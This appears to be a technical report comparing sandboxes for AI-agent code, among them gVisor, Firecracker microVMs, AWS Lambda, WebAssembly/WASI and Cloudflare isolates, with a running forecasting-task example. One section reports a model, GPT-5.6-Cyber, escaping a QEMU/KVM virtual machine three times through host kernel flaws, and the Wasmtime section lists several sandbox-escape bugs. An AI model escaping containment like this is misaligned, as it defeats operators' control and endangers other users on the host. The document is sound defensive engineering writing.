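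They also argue that most apparent compatibility problems are not caused by gVisor. About 13% of the cases failed under runc too, so testing only gVisor would wrongly attribute those failures to it. Problems in gVisor itself affected about 1.7% of all cases, or more than 1,200. These problems were concentrated in a few projects, and a single fix sometimes repaired hundreds of cases. More than ten of the fixes are now part of gVisor.

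Tencent recommends a longer time limit for the first compilation of a Scala project and fewer parallel jobs for builds that use CMake, which suggests that the delays are noticeable in these cases. It did not publish a general speed comparison.

### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Starting a gVisor container by hand is easy, but a company with thousands of agents needs software to create, find, pause and delete their sandboxes. Many companies already use Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines. Kubernetes mostly manages services made up of interchangeable copies, whereas an agent may need one particular environment, with its own files, for hours or days.

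The Agent Sandbox project adds this kind of environment to Kubernetes. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (November 2025) introduced it. A Sandbox is a single long-lived environment, a SandboxTemplate defines its contents and limits, and a SandboxClaim is a request for a Sandbox. An administrator normally writes the template, so the developer does not have to make the security decisions. The developer's program requests a sandbox, sends it commands, reads the output and shuts it down at the end.

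Each sandbox keeps a fixed network name and can have storage that survives a restart. According to Agent Sandbox's feature list, an idle sandbox can also pause to free the machine for other work and resume when it receives network traffic. In the forecasting task, the agent could wait overnight for someone to approve the report and still have its library and cleaned table in the morning.

The interface stays the same whichever isolation technology is underneath. An administrator can choose gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs each pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together) in a lightweight virtual machine. Kata should cause fewer compatibility problems than gVisor because programs use a real Linux kernel, but it needs hardware support for virtualization and has to start a separate kernel for each sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives an example configuration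 in which one line selects the runtime. Agent Sandbox also accepts ordinary containers, so the word "Sandbox" in a configuration file does not guarantee a second kernel.

The project also addresses startup time. Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes Builds a Sandbox CRD for AI Agents* reports that a new pod takes about a second to start, which the maintainers consider too long for an agent. Agent Sandbox can therefore keep a pool of running sandboxes. When a claim arrives, it hands one over and starts a replacement. Google Cloud, which sells a managed version, says that this provides a sandbox in less than a second. However, the sandboxes in the pool use memory while they sit idle.

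gVisor's ability to save and restore a running sandbox could reduce that waste. It writes the processes, open files and memory to disk and can later continue from the same point, even on another machine. In tests that the developers published in November 2026, restoring a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory from a slow disk took 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106 in the older version. It took only 71 milliseconds when the host still had the saved files in memory.

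Sandboxes in a pool start before anyone knows which task they will get, so they can contain only what the template specifies. An administrator could include the forecasting library in the template's image so the agent could skip the risky installation in step 2. Network access is harder to set in advance. Agent Sandbox's hardened example template uses gVisor and blocks all outbound traffic except lookups of internet addresses. It would suit the cleaning and fitting in steps 3 and 4, but it would prevent the agent from downloading the sales file or uploading the report.

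## Firecracker and serverless functions

AWS Lambda is a serverless runtime from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers upload short programs called functions, and Lambda runs them on request, so customers have no server to manage. An online shop might use a function to resize sellers' photos. Functions from many customers run on the same physical machines, and many contain compiled programs that AWS did not write, so AWS has to isolate customers' code from one another. Anyone who runs agent-written code for many users has much the same problem.

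AWS at first ran functions in Linux containers, with separate virtual machines for each customer. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, explain that containers forced AWS to choose between blocking system calls and supporting all its customers' software. It was also hard to pack functions efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) adds that customers wanted faster scaling than traditional virtual machines could provide. AWS therefore wrote Firecracker, an open-source program that runs microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernel and few virtual devices. AWS Lambda has used it since 2018.

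### How the processor separates two kernels

gVisor's second kernel is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. A microVM contains a real Linux kernel, known as the guest kernel, and the processor itself helps to keep it away from the host.

Modern processors have a guest mode for running virtual machines. In guest mode, the guest kernel runs directly on the processor and manages its own processes. But certain operations, such as accessing a device, make the processor stop the guest and return control to the host.

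The processor also keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. Every kernel keeps page tables, which translate the addresses that programs use into locations in memory. For a virtual machine, the processor translates each address twice, first with the guest kernel's tables and then with tables that the host controls, so the guest kernel cannot reach the host's memory by changing its own tables.

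Two pieces of software on the host manage the virtual machine. KVM, part of the Linux kernel, switches the processor in and out of guest mode. A virtual machine monitor, which is an ordinary process, imitates devices such as the disk and the network card. Firecracker is a monitor, and so is QEMU, an older and much larger program. The word "hypervisor" can mean KVM alone or KVM and the monitor together.

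When the Python script in step 3 of the forecasting task reads the sales file, this happens:

1. The script makes a system call, which goes to the guest kernel.
2. The guest kernel works out which blocks of its virtual disk hold the file. If it already has those blocks in memory, it returns the data and the host does nothing.
3. Otherwise, it writes a request for the blocks into memory that Firecracker can read, and notifies the virtual disk. The notification makes the processor leave guest mode, and KVM alerts Firecracker.
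4. Firecracker makes a system call of its own to read the blocks from a disk image on the host.
5. Firecracker puts the data into the guest's memory, and the guest kernel passes it to the script.

Firecracker receives only block numbers, never file names or folders. AWS chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complicated. The code that interprets names and folders runs inside the microVM, so a flaw in it endangers only that microVM.

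The design treats the guest kernel as untrusted. A malicious library might exploit a kernel flaw like Copy Fail and gain full control of the microVM, but it would still need another flaw, in KVM, Firecracker or the processor, to escape. AWS can therefore let programs use every feature of the guest kernel.

### What Firecracker leaves out

QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices, including USB, video and sound hardware. According to Agache and colleagues, it has over 1.4 million lines of code and needs up to 270 different system calls. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, including tests, and is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

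Firecracker imitates a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of an old keyboard controller. The project's website now lists five devices in total. Firecracker has no BIOS, the software that normally starts a computer. The 2020 version could not start Windows without major changes, and it could not move a running virtual machine to another host. These limits hardly affect a Python script that processes a sales file, but an agent that has to test a Windows program needs a different sandbox.

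Firecracker is small partly because it relies on the host's Linux kernel to schedule the microVMs, manage their memory and handle their disk and network traffic. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this adds to the code AWS has to trust. KVM alone accounts for about 120,000 additional lines.

A program called the jailer is meant to limit the damage if an attacker takes over Firecracker itself. Before the guest starts, it puts the Firecracker process into a restricted environment, using many of the kernel features that Docker uses for containers. The process gets its own folder, separate views of processes and networks, and no special privileges. A filter limits it to 24 system calls and checks their arguments.

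Isolation between virtual machines does not stop every information leak. In a side-channel attack such as Spectre, a program infers another program's data from indirect evidence such as timing. Many processors can run two programs on one core at the same time, which is called simultaneous multithreading (SMT) and makes some of these attacks easier. AWS turns SMT off on its Firecracker servers and takes several other precautions, such as preventing microVMs from sharing identical memory pages. Anyone who runs Firecracker on their own servers has to make these changes themselves.

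### Start time, memory and speed

A server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 of Lambda's smallest functions, which use 128 megabytes each, so a small overhead per function adds up. AWS set out to keep the overhead below 10% of each function's memory and processor time. It also wanted functions to start quickly, run almost as fast as they would without a virtual machine, and work without changes to their code. Each function had to use only the resources it needed at the moment, so that AWS could promise customers more resources in total than a server had.

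Agache and colleagues compared Firecracker with QEMU and with Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor from Intel that shares code with Firecracker. Firecracker used about 3 megabytes of memory per microVM, Cloud Hypervisor about 13 and QEMU about 131. QEMU's overhead would roughly halve the number of 128-megabyte functions that fit on a server, while Firecracker's would reduce it by about 2%.

AWS says Firecracker can start a microVM in less than 125 milliseconds and create up to 150 a second on one host, figures that are still on the project's website in 2026. In the 2020 tests, Firecracker with its settings already loaded started about twice as fast as QEMU. When the researchers started 50 microVMs at a time, 99% were ready within 146 milliseconds.

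These times depend on a stripped-down kernel. The standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker does not have. A network connection added about 20 milliseconds. The measurements also ended as soon as the guest kernel started its first process, before any Python library had loaded. An agent service that offers a full Ubuntu system is therefore likely to have slower starts unless it keeps microVMs ready or restores them from saved copies.

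Disk access was Firecracker's weak point in 2020. It managed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because it handled them one at a time. It also did not ensure that written data had reached the disk, so a power failure could lose data that had been reported as saved. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host. AWS considered this adequate for Lambda and expected to improve the disk code, so the figures may not apply to current versions. Slow reads would matter more to a coding agent that compiles a large project than to a function that resizes a photo.

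### A Lambda request, from cold start to reuse

Suppose the company turns step 3 of the forecasting task into a Lambda function that cleans a sales file. The first request takes the longest. The 2020 paper describes the route through AWS's servers, and AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle* covers what happens inside the environment:

1. The request reaches a front-end server, which checks the sender's identity and permissions.
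2. A service called the Worker Manager looks for an idle microVM that already holds this function. There is none yet, so it asks another service to choose a server with spare capacity, which typically takes less than 20 milliseconds.
3. The chosen server takes a microVM from a small pool that it has started in advance.
4. Lambda loads the function's code, starts Python and runs the setup code, which may import libraries or open a database connection. AWS calls this delay a cold start.
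5. The request enters the microVM. The function cleans the file and returns a result.
6. Lambda freezes the environment but keeps it in memory.
7. When another request for the same function arrives, Lambda unfreezes the environment and runs the function without repeating the setup. AWS calls this a warm start.

AWS needs the pool of spare microVMs in step 3 because even 125 milliseconds is too long when a customer is waiting. The average size of the pool is the number of microVMs needed per second multiplied by the time each takes to start, so faster starts also save memory. At eight microVMs per second and 125 milliseconds each, one spare is enough.

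Cold starts affect fewer than 1% of requests, according to AWS, and last from under 100 milliseconds to over a second. The setup code usually contributes most to the delay. For the cleaning function, loading a large data library would probably take longer than starting the microVM.

By default, an environment handles one request at a time. If two sales files arrive together, Lambda uses two environments.

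### What reuse leaves behind

Agache and colleagues illustrate the reuse of environments with a tiny function that returns a number and then adds one to it. The number goes up with every request that reaches the same environment. If each request had a fresh environment, the function would always return zero.

Files in `/tmp` also remain after a request ends. When a function crashes, Lambda restarts its runtime but does not empty `/tmp`. If a function finishes before a background process it started, the process resumes when the next request arrives.

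AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* states that different customers, and different versions of a function, never share an environment. "Customer" means the company with the AWS account. If that company uses a single function to run any Python code its users submit, one user's code could leave a file that the next user's code reads. This can happen even when the microVM works as intended, because the company has let users who should be isolated from each other share one.

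The steps of an agent's task can affect each other in the same way. If the forecasting agent sends the code for all five steps to one general-purpose function, a background process from step 2 could still be running in step 5. AWS advises customers not to keep sensitive data in an environment between requests, and to create separate functions if they need to prevent such leaks.

Useful files, however, may disappear. The request for step 4 might reach a different environment, where `/tmp` does not contain the cleaned table. AWS also shuts down environments every few hours for maintenance, even busy ones. Because Lambda does not guarantee that files will be either kept or deleted, an agent has to save anything it needs outside the environment, and its operator has to remove anything dangerous.

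### Limits on time, disk and state

Lambda launched in 2014 with a limit of 60 seconds per request. According to the AWS news blog, the limit rose to 5 minutes in 2015, 15 minutes in 2018 and 30 minutes in November 2026. Since September 2026, some requests that do not need an immediate answer can run for 90 minutes, but only on Lambda Managed Instances (AWS, 2026). Managed Instances run on servers in the customer's own account and can handle several requests in one environment.

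Most single steps of the forecasting task would fit within these limits, but a whole session might not, because an agent may work for hours or wait for a person to approve its report.

AWS's *Lambda quotas* also lists limits on data. Memory and `/tmp` can each be up to about 10 gigabytes. An ordinary request and its response are limited to 6 megabytes each, so a larger sales file has to go through a storage service. A code package can be up to 250 megabytes after unpacking, while a container image can be up to 10 gigabytes. An operator can prepare an image that includes the forecasting library, but an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another library has to install it in `/tmp` and may have to reinstall it for the next request.

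The limits suit Lambda's economics. AWS oversubscribes its servers, in production promising customers as much as ten times the processor time and memory that the servers have. This works because thousands of unrelated functions are rarely busy at the same moment. An idle environment uses no processor time but still occupies memory, which accounts for about 40% of a server's cost. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model's next message, so keeping its environment in memory for a whole day would be expensive.

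AWS (2025) introduced durable functions for longer jobs. These save their progress after each step and can pause for up to a year. If the forecasting task needed approval before step 5, a durable function could stop after step 4 and continue a week later. However, durable functions save only the results of steps, not the state of the whole machine. Each result is limited to 1 megabyte and the saved data for a whole run to 100 megabytes, so the cleaned table may have to be stored elsewhere. Durable functions work best when a programmer has already divided the job into steps, but an agent that installs tools and edits files as it goes needs its whole environment to persist.

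### MicroVM services for agents

In June, AWS (2026) announced Lambda MicroVMs, a separate service for that kind of session. It is meant for code written by users or AI models. Each user or job gets a microVM that keeps its memory and disk. The microVM can pause when idle and resume later, with no compute charges while paused. InfoQ (2026) reports that the technology site DevelopersIO paused and resumed a small web application on the service without losing its state.

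This service's limits can matter more to a customer than Firecracker's speed. A microVM lasts at most eight hours, so if the forecasting agent asked for approval at five in the afternoon and the manager answered at nine the next morning, the library and the cleaned table would probably be gone. By default, an account can also start only five microVMs per second in each region, while Firecracker can start 150 per second on a single host.

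InfoQ claims that a container escape in one session cannot reach another session or the host. An attacker who escapes the container is still inside the microVM, so the claim holds unless they can also exploit a flaw in KVM or Firecracker.

The agent loop can run separately from the code. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the model and the loop, and the customer's microVM runs the tool calls. The customer chooses the microVM's software and which networks it can reach.

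Sessions that last for days may need a different kind of isolation. AgentCore, another AWS service for agents, offers microVMs for up to eight hours. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that AWS has added an option that lasts up to 14 days and can use graphics processors. It lets several agents work together in a shared session on the same host, which is convenient when they trust each other, but the isolation boundary then surrounds the group rather than each agent.

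In November 2026, AWS also brought Firecracker to customers who already run containers on its cloud. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) explains that one line in a Kubernetes configuration gives a pod its own microVM and kernel. There is no extra charge, but there are several restrictions:

- Sandboxes cannot use a graphics processor directly.
- A machine can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, or 40 on a machine with eight.
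- On machines with SMT, customers get only half the computing power. AWS probably accepts this loss for the same reason that it switches SMT off in Lambda.

For work that keeps the processor busy, the last restriction could double the real cost even though the sandbox itself is free.

Docker, best known for containers, now sells microVMs too. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a service that runs coding agents in microVMs on servers that Docker manages. Developers use the same commands on a laptop and in the cloud, so they can move an agent's work between the two.

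GKE Sandbox lets customers choose between gVisor and microVMs, which run inside the virtual machines that Google rents out, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox can also use Firecracker, and its example configuration keeps two microVMs ready for new tasks.

### MicroVMs, gVisor and containers compared

All three designs still use the host's kernel, but in different ways:

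| | Docker container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers a program's system calls | The host's kernel | The Sentry | A guest Linux kernel |
| System calls to the host that the filter allows | More than 250 | 84 | 24 |
| Needs hardware virtualization | No | No | Yes |

The figure for gVisor is from 2026 and the one for Firecracker is from 2020. The counts also make Firecracker look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the work KVM does inside the host's kernel whenever a guest runs. Firecracker controls KVM through a single system call that accepts many commands, and the filter allows 30 of them.

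Agache and colleagues cite earlier research in which virtual machines used fewer host kernel functions than ordinary programs, but more than programs that brought much of their operating system with them. They also cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. In AWS's experience, virtual machine monitors mostly use this frequently used, well-tested code. This supports Firecracker's design, although 3% of the bugs in a kernel as large as Linux is still a worrying number.

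In a table for developers comparing agent sandboxes, Anthropic rates the isolation of both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly. It rates gVisor's effect on performance as medium to high and that of virtual machines as high. The table is a poor guide to Firecracker's overhead because it contains no measurements and puts Firecracker in the same row as QEMU, which used more than 40 times as much additional memory as Firecracker in AWS's tests.

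The choice between a microVM and gVisor should probably depend more on the type of work than on a general rating. A microVM's guest kernel can answer many system calls without involving the host, so a microVM should be better than gVisor for compiling software, as long as its disk is fast enough. gVisor has the advantage on rented servers without hardware virtualization.

According to the Firecracker paper, no single layer can stop all hardware side-channel attacks, and operators also have to change the host's settings. An AWS guide to Agent Sandbox therefore overstates Firecracker's protection by listing hardware side channels among the things that its microVMs protect against.

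### What an escape from QEMU means for Firecracker

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, escaped from a QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times. It first used known flaws in the host's kernel, then previously unknown ones after the researcher rebuilt QEMU from its latest source code. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the security company's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine has too much attack surface and that even a virtual display adds to it.

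That conclusion supports using a smaller monitor. Firecracker has no virtual display and far less code that could contain a flaw, and an attacker who took it over would still have to get past the jailer. But Firecracker depends on KVM and the host's kernel, as QEMU does, and leaving out devices does not remove flaws in either. The experiment also ran on one developer's computer with a different monitor, so it provides no estimate of how often a model would escape from Firecracker.

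Updates do not protect against every known flaw. AWS patches its Lambda servers by replacing them with new ones that run an updated system, so an old flaw is unlikely to survive on a forgotten machine. The researcher at Trail of Bits installed every available update between tests, but the model then used public flaws that had no packaged fix. Operators who give agents like this one a microVM should therefore keep other customers' data and valuable passwords off the same host.

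## WebAssembly and other restricted language runtimes

A microVM gives a program a small computer of its own, whereas a restricted language runtime lets it only calculate and use its own memory. For anything else, the program has to call a function that the surrounding software supplies.

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable instruction format. Compilers can translate code written in languages like C or Rust into it. Browsers ran it first, but servers can also run it using runtimes such as Wasmtime, which the Bytecode Alliance maintains. The software that loads a WebAssembly program is called its embedder. On a web page this is the browser, and for an agent it might be the service that runs the model's code. Functions that the embedder supplies are called host functions because they run outside the sandbox.

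### What happens before a module runs

A WebAssembly program comes as a module, a file that contains functions, the amount of memory they need, and a list of imports, the functions it expects from outside. W3C's *WebAssembly Specification*, from the body that sets web standards, divides the module's life into several phases:

1. Decoding converts the file into a form that the runtime can work with.
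2. Validation checks every function. Each instruction must receive the right number and type of values, and each jump must lead to a permitted place in the same function. If an instruction adds two numbers and only one is available, the runtime rejects the whole module.
3. Instantiation sets up the module's memory and connects each import to a function from the embedder.
4. Invocation starts one of the functions that the module makes available.

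The runtime also translates the module into machine code, which keeps return addresses in memory that the module cannot read or change. A return address records where to continue after a function ends. This protection prevents an attack in which someone supplies more input than the program has room for, overwriting a return address to redirect the program.

Validation cannot detect malicious code. A module that deletes every file it has permission to delete is valid, and so is one that loops forever. The embedder therefore also needs a time limit.

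### One memory access, from index to bounds check

A module's memory is a single row of bytes, numbered from zero. *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), from the team behind SpiderMonkey, Firefox's WebAssembly engine, uses an example with one page of memory. A page is 65,536 bytes, so the last byte is number 65,535.

Suppose the program loads a four-byte number. It supplies an index, which it works out while running, and the instruction contains a fixed offset. The runtime adds the two and allows the load only if

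index + offset + 4 ≤ 65,536

Otherwise the program stops with an error called a trap.

| Index | Offset | Bytes requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 500 | 65,500 to 65,503 | The load succeeds |
| 65,000 | 534 | 65,534 to 65,537 | Trap, because the last two bytes are outside |
| 4,294,967,295 | 17 | 4,294,967,312 to 4,294,967,315 | Trap |

In the last row, the index and the offset are 32-bit numbers. If the runtime kept only 32 bits of their sum, it would get 16, a valid address, so the standard requires a 33-bit sum.

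The runtime then adds the address where this memory begins in the embedder's process. If it begins at 7,000,000,000, the first load in the table reads from 7,000,065,500. The runtime never exposes the starting address to the module. The module also cannot access anything before that address, since the index cannot be negative.

Checking every memory access takes time, so SpiderMonkey normally avoids these checks on 64-bit machines. It reserves 4 gigabytes of addresses for each memory, as much as a 32-bit index can reach, but makes only the first 65,536 bytes usable. The processor stops any access to the rest. The unused addresses take up almost no physical memory. A further reserved area covers small offsets past the end, and SpiderMonkey checks larger offsets explicitly.

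Wasmtime also relies on the processor by default. According to Wasmtime's *Security*, the runtime reserves another 2 gigabytes in front of the memory in case a compiler error makes an index negative. A correct program can never reach this reserved region.

Rossberg (2025) announced version 3.0 of the standard, which also allows 64-bit addresses and so more than 4 gigabytes of memory. A runtime cannot reserve every address that a 64-bit index can reach, so it must again check explicitly that each access is within bounds. The SpiderMonkey team reports slowdowns of 10% to more than 100%, and recommends 64-bit memories only for programs that need the extra space. Most sales files would fit within 4 gigabytes.

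### WASI and access to one folder

A module without imports cannot open a file, read the clock or print text, which makes it very safe but limits its use. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) defines standard functions for files, clocks, random numbers, network connections and other system services. According to WASI's *Security* document, a module has no access to any of these until the embedder grants it.

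Wasmtime's *WASI tutorial* demonstrates this with a short C program that copies a file. The program contains nothing about WebAssembly or sandboxes.

1. The user runs it without granting any folders. It cannot open the file `test.txt`, although the file is in the current folder.
2. The user adds `--dir=.` and `--dir=/tmp` to the command. Wasmtime opens the current folder and `/tmp` in advance and gives the program a handle for each. The copy now works.
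3. The user gives the program a path that starts in `/tmp` but leads out of it to the system's password file. Wasmtime refuses, and would do so even if the user had permission to change that file.

Every WASI file function takes a folder handle and a path relative to that folder. WASI does not permit absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system. In the tutorial, the C library inside the module converts ordinary paths into a folder handle and a relative path, so the programmer does not have to change the code. The runtime rejects any path that leads out of the folder, including through a symbolic link.

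For step 3 of the forecasting task, the operator could give the cleaning script access to only one folder, containing a copy of the sales file. A serious error in the script could ruin that copy, but the script could not access the analyst's other documents.

Since version 0.2, WASI has had separate imports for file and network access, so an operator can see which of these permissions a program requests before running it. The embedder still has to decide which addresses a program with network access may contact. The current version, 0.3, released in June 2026, mainly improves how programs wait for slow operations.

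### ToolPro: one function for every outside effect

An embedder can also give a program no access to files or network connections. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPro, a system that lets the model's program call only one function outside the sandbox.

The researchers, from Peking University, wanted to reduce the number of turns in the agent loop. If an agent has to change who can see ten notes in a note-taking app, it normally makes ten separate tool calls. With ToolPro the model writes one program with a loop:

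1. The model writes a short program in Rust. The client checks that the program contains the necessary calls and that results from earlier calls can feed into later ones.
2. The service rewrites the program into a restricted form. Every outside action becomes `CALL`, with the name of an operation, its arguments, and a label of READ or WRITE. The service rejects threads, unsafe memory operations and direct use of files or the network.
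3. A compiler translates the program into WebAssembly, and Wasmtime runs it.
4. At each `CALL`, the service checks the label against its own list, carries out the operation and returns the result to the program.
5. If the program fails to compile or crashes, the system repairs it with the help of the error messages and runs it again, up to a fixed number of attempts. After that, the agent goes back to making one call at a time.

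Running a program again could repeat its effects. In one test task, the program changes the status of a customer's order, replaces the items and adds an entry to an exchange log. If the program crashes after adding the entry, a second run would add it again. ToolPro therefore records the result of every completed WRITE. When the repaired program makes the same WRITE with the same arguments, it receives the recorded result and the service does nothing. ToolPro always repeats READ calls, since they change nothing.

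If the repaired program changes the arguments or order of completed WRITE calls, ToolPro stops replaying results and returns to single calls. Liu and colleagues prove that under these rules, repairs never cause the service to receive a completed WRITE twice. The proof covers only writes that ToolPro has recorded. If a service makes a change but its reply gets lost, the log cannot prevent a repeat, and the service would have to recognize the duplicate request itself. Replay also does not reverse a change that was wrong in the first place.

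The researchers tested ToolPro on three open-source applications: Memos for notes, Directus for database records and MinIO for file storage. They compared it with an agent that made one call at a time. In addition to simple loops, they used four harder tasks, three about customers' orders and one that sorted documents across MinIO and Memos:

| Task | Measure | One call at a time | ToolPro |
|---|---|---|---|
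| Orders | Average time | 30.16 s | 17.91 s |
| Orders | Accuracy | 60% | 93% |
| Documents | Average time | 52.68 s | 24.54 s |
| Documents | Accuracy | 20% | 80% |

On the document task, ToolPro also cut the data the client sent, including prompts to the model, by 96.1%. The accuracy figures come from few runs, usually five per test, so 20% and 80% probably mean one and four successes out of five.

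The time savings depend heavily on network delay. In a test with eight changes to notes, Liu and colleagues varied the round trip, the time for a request to reach the service and the answer to return. They compared the compiled program with ToolPro's more efficient method of making single calls. With a 1-millisecond round trip, the program took 15.51 seconds and the single calls took 14.50. With a 2-second round trip, the program took 17.51 seconds and the single calls took 30.50. These times are consistent with the program needing one round trip and the single calls needing eight. If so, the two methods would take the same time with a round trip of about 150 milliseconds, which is plausible between continents but long within a country. ToolPro estimates both times and chooses the faster method.

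The program's fixed overhead is mostly the time taken to write and compile it. For a task that read ten users' notes, the model took 7.3 seconds to write the program and the compiler took 5.4, out of about 18 seconds in total. WebAssembly modules can start very quickly, but this helps little if each one takes five seconds to compile first. Rust still did better than Go, another compiled language, which took 50 seconds on one of the order tasks and succeeded in only 40% of runs.

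ToolPro's most useful security feature is its single `CALL`, which lets the service log every outside action, refuse some of them, and keep passwords and access tokens out of the module. The experiments measured speed, traffic and accuracy but did not include attacks. `CALL` also provides no check on whether the model has interpreted the task correctly. If the service allows a program to delete notes, a misled model can write a valid program that deletes all of them.

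### Running Python with Pyodide

Most forecasting scripts are in Python, which programmers don't normally compile to WebAssembly. Pyodide instead provides the standard Python interpreter, CPython, as a WebAssembly module, which is possible because CPython is written in C. When an agent writes a script, Pyodide loads the text into the module's memory and the interpreter runs it there. The script itself doesn't need to be compiled to WebAssembly, so the agent can run it, read any error message and try again within seconds.

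The C code in pandas and NumPy must also be compiled to WebAssembly. The Pyodide project provides builds of these and many other scientific packages. Its installer can also fetch packages written purely in Python from PyPI, the public package registry. The agent cannot use a package that contains compiled code unless someone has built it for WebAssembly.

Pyodide cannot start other programs, because a WebAssembly module has no way to launch a second process. This rules out most of what a coding agent does in a terminal, such as running a compiler or a separate tool to unpack an archive. Ordinary threads and direct network connections don't work either. Files normally exist only in memory, so output such as a cleaned table disappears with the module unless the embedder saves it.

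Pyodide runs inside a JavaScript environment, such as a browser or Node.js, and lets Python code call JavaScript functions. This is convenient for a web page but weakens the sandbox. If the surrounding JavaScript can read the company's files or use a logged-in account, the Python script may be able to do so too, even if WebAssembly itself has no flaw. An operator who uses Pyodide to run an agent's code should therefore put it in a separate JavaScript environment with no access to sensitive files or accounts.

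CPython can also run on WASI without JavaScript. It has supported WASI since version 3.11, according to *PEP 816* (Cannon, 2025), which sets out which WASI versions each Python release should support. This gives the operator the folder-by-folder permissions described above, but far fewer ready-made scientific packages are available than for Pyodide.

### JavaScript isolates in a shared process

Cloudflare Workers is a serverless runtime that runs customers' JavaScript in V8, the engine from Google's Chrome browser, instead of giving each customer a container or microVM. V8 can divide one process into many isolates, each with its own memory and JavaScript objects. Code in one isolate cannot refer to an object in another, much as a WebAssembly module cannot address anything outside its own memory.

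A new isolate does not need its own operating system or process, so it can start within a few milliseconds. A single process can hold hundreds of isolates from different customers. Isolates have no general access to the server's files or programs, and use functions that Cloudflare supplies for web requests and storage. Cloudflare's service also runs WebAssembly modules, and runs Python by putting Pyodide inside an isolate.

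In 2025 Cloudflare adapted this design for agents in a feature called Code Mode. As in ToolPro, the model writes a short program that makes several tool calls. The program is in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and runs in a new isolate without general internet access.

Because customers share a process, a flaw in V8 could expose the memory of every isolate in that process. V8 is large and complicated, and Google has repeatedly had to patch flaws that attackers were already using against Chrome users. Cloudflare therefore restricts the whole process with Linux features similar to those that Docker uses, and can move a suspicious program into its own process.

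Sharing a process also makes timing attacks such as Spectre more dangerous, because another customer's data is in the same address space. While a program's code is running, Cloudflare stops the clock that the program can read. Cloudflare also does not allow threads, which a program could use to build its own clock. These measures make such attacks harder and slower but do not remove the underlying processor flaw.

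### Is the isolation "bulletproof"?

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for WebAssembly, that it provides "bulletproof isolation", and cites a post on a developers' blog in support. The paper proposes a safeguard for AI agents that trade on financial markets. An AI system translates a company's rules, such as a limit on the size of a trade, into Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs. Lean must prove that a proposed trade follows the rules before the trade can go ahead. The proof checker and the agent's tools would run in WebAssembly.

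The claim has some basis. Rashie correctly objects to Docker's shared kernel, and according to WebAssembly's *Soundness*, the rules of the language guarantee that a valid module reads and writes only the locations that it defines. But the guarantee applies to the language, and the processor runs compiled machine code, which can do things the language forbids if the compiler makes a mistake.

In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws at once, three times as many as in all of 2025, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). They had found 11 of them in three weeks with the help of AI tools. Two of the flaws were critical because they could let a module reach memory outside its own.

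Both critical flaws were compiler errors. One was in Winch, a compiler that Wasmtime does not use by default, according to *JLSEC-2026-1361* (2026), an entry in the Julia programming language's security database. The other was in Cranelift, the default compiler, but only on Arm processors. It affected only 64-bit memories, and only if the operator had switched off the default protections against Spectre, according to a separate Julia entry, *Wasmtime*. Anyone who kept the default settings was therefore safe from both flaws, but an attacker could have escaped from some other valid configurations.

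The Cranelift flaw counts especially against a claim of mathematical certainty, because it was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified. A later change introduced the error, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. Once the developers updated the model, verification found the error. They now plan to run the verification automatically on every change to the rules in that part of the compiler.

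The number of flaws alone is an unfair measure of Wasmtime, since its developers were searching unusually hard and found nothing new in the last of the three weeks. But its isolation was imperfect before the search, and there is no reason to think the search found every flaw. An attacker who escapes has the permissions of the process that runs Wasmtime, which uses the host's kernel just as a container does. Operators who run hostile code should therefore put the runtime inside a container with few permissions or, better, a microVM.

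Host functions can fail even when the compiler is correct. Three flaws in Wasmtime's file functions in 2026 affected the folder permissions on which WASI depends:

- In May, OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0149* (2026) recorded a missing check in the function that opens files. A module could get around a ban on writing and erase a file's contents.
- In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, described a gap in the functions that rename and link files. They checked the permissions of folders but not those of the files themselves, so a module could overwrite files that it was only supposed to read.
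- RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) concerns an error in how Wasmtime interpreted certain paths, which let a module reach files outside its folder. It has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

The developers fixed all three in new releases, and none involved the memory model. A module could stay within its own memory and still damage the sales file through a host function that did more than the operator intended.

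Rashie also claims that WebAssembly makes it "mathematically impossible" to hijack a program's control flow, meaning the order in which its instructions run. WebAssembly's *Security* contradicts this. The bounds check applies to the module's memory as a whole, so an error in a C library can still overwrite neighboring data inside it. An attacker may then be able to make the program call a function the programmer didn't intend, as long as that function has the right type. The attacker cannot add new machine code or jump into the middle of a function.

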